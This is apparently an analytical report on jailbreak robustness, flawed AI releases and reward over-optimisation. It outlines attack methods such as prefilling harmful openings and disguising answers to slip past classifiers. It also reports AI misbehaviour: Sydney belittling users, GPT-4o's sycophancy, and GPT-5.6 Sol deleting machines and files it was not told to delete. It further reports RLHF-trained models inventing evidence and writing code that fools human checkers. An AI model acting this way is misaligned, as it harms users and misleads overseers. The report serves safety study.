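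Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protected it less than it seemed to, since an attacker could develop an attack on an open model and then use it elsewhere. The low figure for Claude shows that attacks didn't always transfer. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have transferred so well to OpenAI's models because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Three years later, a guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks found on small open models that still worked directly on frontier systems.

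### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training. The models produced harmful answers 69 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively. When the researchers made each reply start with an apology and a refusal, those rates fell to 2 and 1 per cent, almost as low as those of the tuned versions.

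They then compared the tuned and base models word by word. For a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they calculated at each position $k$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before that position. This is the same measure of distance that the preference-tuning objective uses as a penalty, applied to one token at a time. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. So once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the tuned models' failure rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

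RLHF encourages this because the reward model scores only answers that the chatbot writes itself. Once the chatbot reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces an answer that starts by complying, so training rarely penalises anything after the opening. Human-written examples don't help either, since people rarely write an answer that gives half the instructions for a crime and then stops. Standard refusal tests also miss the problem because they count how often the model declines harmful requests, and a model can pass with only its opening words changed.

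Qi and colleagues got better results by training on those unnatural examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The later *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful reply goes on, so the information needed to stop is present even when the model keeps writing.

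### What a robustness score measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Wei and colleagues accepted any on-topic reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, required at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A reply that agrees to help but contains only generalities counts as a success under the first standard but not the second.

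The stricter standard better reflects real danger, because a jailbreak can also make a model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a hard science exam to test two attacks that disguise requests. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other.

Language models usually grade jailbreak attempts, and they make mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak only when three automatic graders agreed that the reply complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful content. When people on the team checked 600 cases, they found that the graders had wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3 per cent of the cases where there was none and had missed 23.6 per cent of the real ones. Scores from such a system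 will therefore tend to make the model look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 3 per cent chance of complying with each request on each attempt. Model B always complies with the same ten requests and never with the other 90. If the attempts are independent, an attacker's expected success rate against Model A after $k$ attempts at each request is $1-(1-0.03)^k$.

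| Attempts allowed per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 78% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% |

Model A looks more than three times as robust as Model B when an attacker gets one attempt, but it fails on almost everything when the attacker gets 100. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who repeats a failed idea will succeed less often than the formula predicts, and one who learns from each refusal will succeed more often.

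Because persistent attackers usually get something eventually, many testers now measure how many hours of expert work or how much money a jailbreak takes. They often look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks are the most important kind where weapons are concerned, since a novice would need reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Narrower jailbreaks can still have consequences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that an alleged jailbreak confined to narrow cyber tasks led the US government to intervene.

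These scores mean little without the rate of false refusals, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect robustness score but be useless. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national security risks, therefore calls for safeguards that stop hostile users without making the model less useful to everyone else.

### Classifiers that screen the conversation

Since 2025, the largest published gains have come from separate safeguards added around the model. A screening classifier is a model that reads what the user sends, what the chatbot writes, or both, and blocks harmful exchanges. Anthropic builds its classifiers from written lists of allowed and forbidden content. A language model generates examples of each, and the developers translate many of them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks before training the classifier on them. The output classifier scores the reply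 as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through, so its protection does not depend on how the reply began.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six.

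The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic reworked it. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives results for the new version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

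Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not fix weaknesses during the week. It also used different questions from the earlier trial. Still, it showed that the bounty result was not proof that no universal jailbreak existed.

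Further testing of those classifiers found more weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a request through innocent material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. To save money, they later added a first check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a small program that reads the chatbot's internal activity while the chatbot writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic on to a full classifier.

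The table compares the systems. A high-risk flaw is an attack that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
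| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version adds only 3.5 per cent as much computation as the first system does, and it refuses about one request in 2,000. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one flaw in 198,000 attempts. If it were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the first system, they would expect to find 3.7 flaws, but would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

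No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production version in roughly 1,700 hours. None had found one for the two-stage version either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result therefore depends on who takes part. The production version may well be more robust than the two-stage version, but the people best able to break it may not have tried.

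In 2023, Wei and colleagues warned that a safeguard has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weaker filter can't detect harmful requests that it can't interpret. The probe is less exposed to this problem than a small separate filter because it uses the chatbot's own processing. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, which is why combining them worked better than combining two external classifiers.

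### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The institute also compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

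That fortyfold increase applies to one of the best-defended subjects on one well-defended model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer can truthfully report a large improvement in safeguards while users can still easily obtain most of what its model should refuse.

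More capable models are hardly better at resisting jailbreaks. The institute compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a large public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in exam scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much a company invests in them.

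Results from summer 2026 fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, broke known jailbreak techniques into 67 building blocks and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested all 1,500 on four flagship models and called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five fields, which covered weapons and cyberattacks. They also estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one universal jailbreak with the random method.

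| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. Their components came mostly from public sources, and other companies already had working defences against them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, concludes that these weaknesses therefore look like a matter of investment, and adds that an attacker refused by one model can try another.

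The zeros don't rule out working attacks. If 0.3 per cent of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked on a model, there would be over 300,000 working attacks, but 1,000 random draws would still find none about one time in twenty. The expert's failure makes a rate that high less likely, but both sets were static, meaning the testers fixed every attack in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

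Adaptive attacks break strong defences. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model had withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. Static tests are an inexpensive way to find weak models, but passing them is weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker. All four models on the leaderboard now have successors.

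### Expected failures and missed ones

Developers have long expected jailbreaks without knowing which ones would work. Before its public demonstration, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak and that new techniques might defeat them. Its bounty programme had searched for a universal jailbreak for two months and found none. The public then found a weakness while the system was still a trial, before customers depended on it. By the definitions used here, earlier testing missed that weakness, even though the company had predicted something like it.

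The 2023 results were also mixed. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, but it still answered some. Both OpenAI and Anthropic knew about jailbreaks and had updated their models to resist them, but their testing had not stopped combinations of simple techniques from breaking both models on requests the companies had chosen themselves.

Some tests did catch failures in time. One bounty report on Anthropic's prototype looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. A test of the classifier alone would not have found this. FAR.AI's results don't show whether the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't tested for the weaknesses, had tested but missed them, or knew about them. The UK institute's published comparison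 does not name its two models.

Anthropic's deployment plans assume that some attacks will succeed. The company proposes to watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and update the defences when a new attack method appears. A developer can do this only while it runs the model itself. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that people could reuse a single fixed attack on many different requests. DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

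## First explanation: the failure was known but nothing obliged the developer to stop

Researchers had described all four failures before many of the releases that made them notorious. Casper and colleagues listed them together in 2023, and tests for sycophancy had been public since 2022. According to the first explanation, developers already knew enough to act, but they had no rule requiring them to stop a launch over a bad result or a missing test for a known problem, and competition gave them a reason not to adopt one.

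In the strongest version of this view, untested failures also reflect the developer's priorities. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the company launched the April 2025 update without a pre-release test for it. OpenAI later admitted that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked.

Several former employees had criticised OpenAI's priorities before that. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of very powerful AI, resigned days after the launch of the original GPT-4o in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, told the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald republished, that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher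 who later ran his own tests of ChatGPT, thinks the company may underestimate the worst risks because it skips important evaluations, such as training its most advanced models further to simulate misuse, an example reported by Outsource Accelerator.

These critics were mostly worried about severe misuse and future systems, so their statements are better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about why ChatGPT flattered people. Lawsuits have since applied the argument to ordinary conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT, blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Fortune, 2025).

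### Bing's trial in India

In early February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. It soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved Roose and that Roose was not happily married. Other users found it belligerent. Microsoft had already tried an earlier version on the public, which makes Bing a useful case even though belligerence is almost the opposite of sycophancy.

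On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that when she threatened to report Sydney, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that the company had started testing the feature in India in late 2020. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes another forum user who wanted the company to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative didn't seem to know what the complaints were about.

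A week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that 71 per cent of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. It had also found that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company argued that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab". Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

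Even if Scott was right about the lab, the Indian trial involved real users, and at least one had reported the behaviour more than two months before the launch. It is less clear whether anyone who could have delayed the launch knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. If that is the whole story, reading user complaints would have helped Microsoft more than a stricter release rule.

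Other accounts suggest that people with more influence had been warned. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised against adding the model without further training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft ran the Indian tests without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint committee that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

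Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later reversed that denial, according to a letter to OpenAI from two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book excerpt, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors. The lack of approval is therefore fairly well established, but Kokotajlo is the main source for the claim that the safety board knew about the behaviour and let the launch go ahead.

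Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the preparations, writing that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms before release. But if a partner can bypass a review board, and the board doesn't intervene when it finds out, requiring review is close to having no rule at all. Matsakis also cites the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law does not require.

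### How much time testers had

Critics of OpenAI also object to the short time it has given testers. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests to meet GPT-4o's May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of OpenAI's testing team confirmed to the Post that the tests took one week. The representative considered this enough time but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed". Managers had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. So a bad result could have changed what OpenAI released, even if the launch date was hard to move.

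In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened testing further. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had days, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and gives competition with Meta, Google and xAI as the reason. Both articles relay the same Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate each other.

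Seven lawsuits followed in November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In a press release, the Tech Justice Law Project attributes the short testing of GPT-4o to OpenAI's wish to beat Google's Gemini to market. The table separates what OpenAI has confirmed from what others report or allege.

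| Release | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months of testing | Financial Times report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of tests for catastrophic risks | OpenAI's representative confirmed it |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nine days of safety testing | Unnamed sources in Fortune (2024) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI cut months of testing to a week to beat Gemini | Plaintiffs' allegation |
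| o3, April 2025 | Days of testing | People involved, in the Financial Times; OpenAI says automation made testing more efficient |

The press release supports its claim with the word "squeezed", from the Post's interview. The word confirms that the schedule was tight, but not that OpenAI had planned months of tests or that it shortened them because of Gemini.

A larger problem is that these reports are only loosely connected to the failures in ordinary chats. The week of tests in 2024 covered catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and running them for longer would not have measured flattery. The sycophantic update also came almost a year after the disputed launch. OpenAI had measured o3's higher hallucination rate and released the model anyway. More time would not have changed that decision unless the company had also been willing to act on the result.

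OpenAI was narrowing its formal rules for catastrophic risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* on 16 April that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The sycophantic update began rolling out eight days later. The old framework would probably not have stopped the update either, because flattering individual users is different from manipulating a population.

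### Grok and changes that bypass model testing

A chatbot's behaviour can change without any change to the model. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology a few days later, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. The update added instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people, so Grok tended to echo extremist posts.

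The weaknesses in both the model and xAI's process had precedents. Microsoft had publicly described Bing copying users' tone in February 2023. In May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation and circumvented the review process. The company promised new checks on such changes. In its July apology, xAI did not describe any test of the new instructions before they went live.

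A developer usually spends days or weeks evaluating a new model. New instructions can reach every user within minutes and are easy to regard as ordinary software maintenance. OpenAI had similarly expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, although it involved new training.

Requiring full model testing for every small change would also delay fixes. OpenAI's quickest remedy for the flattery in GPT-4o was a new system prompt, which weeks of compulsory testing would have held up. A short automatic test on each change would cause much less delay, and a test using a few dozen provocative posts would probably have revealed the problem with Grok's new instructions.

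### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

The clearest recent example of a developer stating a risk before release concerns coding agents, which act on a user's computer as well as writing replies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July 2026, and within about a week users reported that it had deleted files and databases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its public record of AI incidents, notes that the losses followed warnings from OpenAI.

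Those warnings were in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company had tested Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, by having it take the next step in coding sessions from OpenAI staff. It compared Sol with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and used a monitoring model to grade the severity of any misbehaviour. Sol more often took actions in the second-highest severity category, which covers things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

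In one example from internal use, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol couldn't find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

OpenAI released the model with the advice that users should supervise its coding work, especially on long tasks, and stressed that the absolute rate of such behaviour was low. A low rate can still produce a steady stream of incidents. If one coding session in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion and people ran a million sessions a day, about ten people a day would lose data. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish a rate in the text of the card.)

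The company had not predicted the exact fault. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that the deletions usually happened when users gave the model full access to their computer without sandboxing, a safeguard that limits what a program can reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

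OpenAI had also drawn some reassurance from a test of whether the model could finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a combined measure that also counted finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful as a safeguard, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. It is unknown whether those instructions would have prevented the deletions.

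Even so, OpenAI knew about the general risk. It had found destructive overreach in the model before release, judged it rare enough and released the model. A better test might have found the `$HOME` mistake, but the decision to accept the general risk did not depend on finding it.

### What changed after May 2025

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

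Some of this is visible in later releases. In May 2025 OpenAI was still studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT separately from its release process. By GPT-5.6, it was testing for such reliance before launch in long simulated conversations. It also tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and estimated how often misbehaviour would occur in ordinary chats. When it updated ChatGPT's models the following month, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for the August versions.

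There is no clear public case of OpenAI holding back a ChatGPT model under the new rule because it flattered users, hallucinated or had a bad personality. GPT-5.6 started with a restricted release, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes access limited to partners approved by the US government, which is not evidence that OpenAI held the model back over its behaviour. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists, because a company that fixes a fault and launches two weeks late has little reason to announce the delay.

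GPT-5.6 shows how much discretion the rule leaves. OpenAI had named reliability as a possible reason to block a launch, but the new model passed even though OpenAI's tests found that it went beyond what users intended more often than the old one. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT also rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, which OpenAI judged within its safety bar. The 2025 promise set no numerical limit for any of these behaviours, so outsiders can't check whether a release broke it.

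Even written conditions can be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a high cyber risk occurred together with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The dispute concerned cyberattacks, for which OpenAI has more formal rules than it has for flattery or tone.

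### Why a warning may not justify delay

Defenders of the developers can reply that warnings look much stronger after something has gone wrong. Some testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose that five of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about four of those five and about a fifth of the sound ones. A company that cancelled every update its testers felt uneasy about would cancel 23, of which 19 were sound.

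This is a good argument against cancelling a release over a vague concern, but a weaker one against investigating it. OpenAI could have run published sycophancy tests on the candidate, and a few days of testing would have been much less disruptive than a public rollback. Similarly, Gupta's one angry forum post was reason enough to read more of the conversations from India, though not to abandon Bing's chatbot.

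Another objection is that every model has known flaws. If any measured hallucination blocked a release, no chatbot could launch. Forbidding a new model to be worse than the old one on any measure sounds more reasonable, but chance alone would often trigger such a rule. In its simulated chats, OpenAI flags a change as significant if a difference that large, in either direction, would arise by chance up to one time in ten. For a model that is exactly as good as its predecessor on 20 independent measures, the probability of looking significantly worse on at least one is

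$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A workable rule therefore needs limits on how much worse a model may get, and these should be stricter for deleting someone's files than for a slightly odd tone. Setting the limits before the results come in would also make it harder to explain away a bad result under pressure to launch.

Delaying GPT-5.6 Sol because of the coding risk would also have denied its improvements to all users, including those who never used the model for coding. On a test of medical questions designed for clinicians, it scored 60.5 out of 100, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30 per cent less often.

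A developer can often release a model and restrict the risky part. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features in 2024 to continue its safety work. For GPT-5.6, it could have withheld full access to users' computers, or required sandboxing, until it understood the destructive behaviour better. Some programmers would have found that inconvenient, but everyone else could still have used the new model.

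## Second explanation: tests and training rewarded the same thing

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update was probably accurate, because users did seem to like the new version. According to the second explanation, the problem was that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then took their approval as evidence that it was ready. If a developer does both, any behavior that wins undeserved approval is rewarded in training and also raises the test score. A stricter release rule wouldn't help, because there would be no bad test result.

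Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it after a few minutes, and how a reward model that imitates such ratings scores it. Training raises the reward model's score. People can see that something is wrong if they rate the answers lower as the score rises, but not if their ratings improve while correctness doesn't. In that case, a test that relies on their ratings will show an improvement.

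### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a chatbot can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both models.

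Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and the model it started from. With reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $R = 0$ is the quality of the starting model. The constant $a$ sets the size of the early gains, and $b$ sets how quickly they wear off. The slope is $a - b - b\ln d$, so quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It is back to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out.

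The table uses invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. It also assumes that the small reward model's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance $d$, because Gao and colleagues found that this score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

| Distance $d$ | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.98 |
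| 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.00 |

The chatbot is about equally good at distances 1 and 5, but its score is five times as high at 5. A developer who saw only the score would keep training well past the point where quality peaks.

Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in score is error. That makes progress slower than it looks, but it doesn't make the chatbot worse. Quality can fall only if the reward model misjudges answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the chatbot then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

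Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts that quality will be higher by $b\,d \ln k$. In the example, reaching distance 5 in four rounds would give a quality of 4.4 instead of 0.98. This prediction is optimistic because it assumes that every round starts again at the beginning of the same curve.

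The formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional comparisons help, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That term increases by only about 40 per cent over this 500-fold range, so a developer can't easily solve the problem by buying more labels.

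In both studies, the judge of "true" quality was itself a model. The curve therefore shows how a reward model's scores diverge from the judge's, but it doesn't capture the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### An over-optimised model at Meta

Meta ran into the same problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before each release, reward models compared the new version's replies with the old one's. On conversations from users, successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on those conversations, but only 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testing. In the week-long A/B test that followed, a measure of how much active users engaged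 with the characters fell by 2.9 per cent, while the share of users who engaged hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the model. They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and aim for about 60.

The A/B test caught this fault because it did not depend on the reward model. But it measured engagement, which was also the goal of training, so it could not show whether a model engaged people in ways that were bad for them. Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement. Their main published measures of replies include emoji use and preachiness, but not whether the model agrees with users who are wrong.

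### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues used real people to test the other gap, between human judgement and correctness, on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its answer. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, using three different rewards. Two were for the reading task and came from reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. The third rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the programming benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

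Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements. In the table, "wrong answers accepted" covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
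|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had picked between the two answers at random.

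The trained reading models invented more believable evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its error was easy to find because the code was clear.

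People did not put in less effort. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded actual correctness. The models got more answers right, and people accepted wrong ones far less often than after the original training. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce persuasive errors, and the main problem was the flawed reward.

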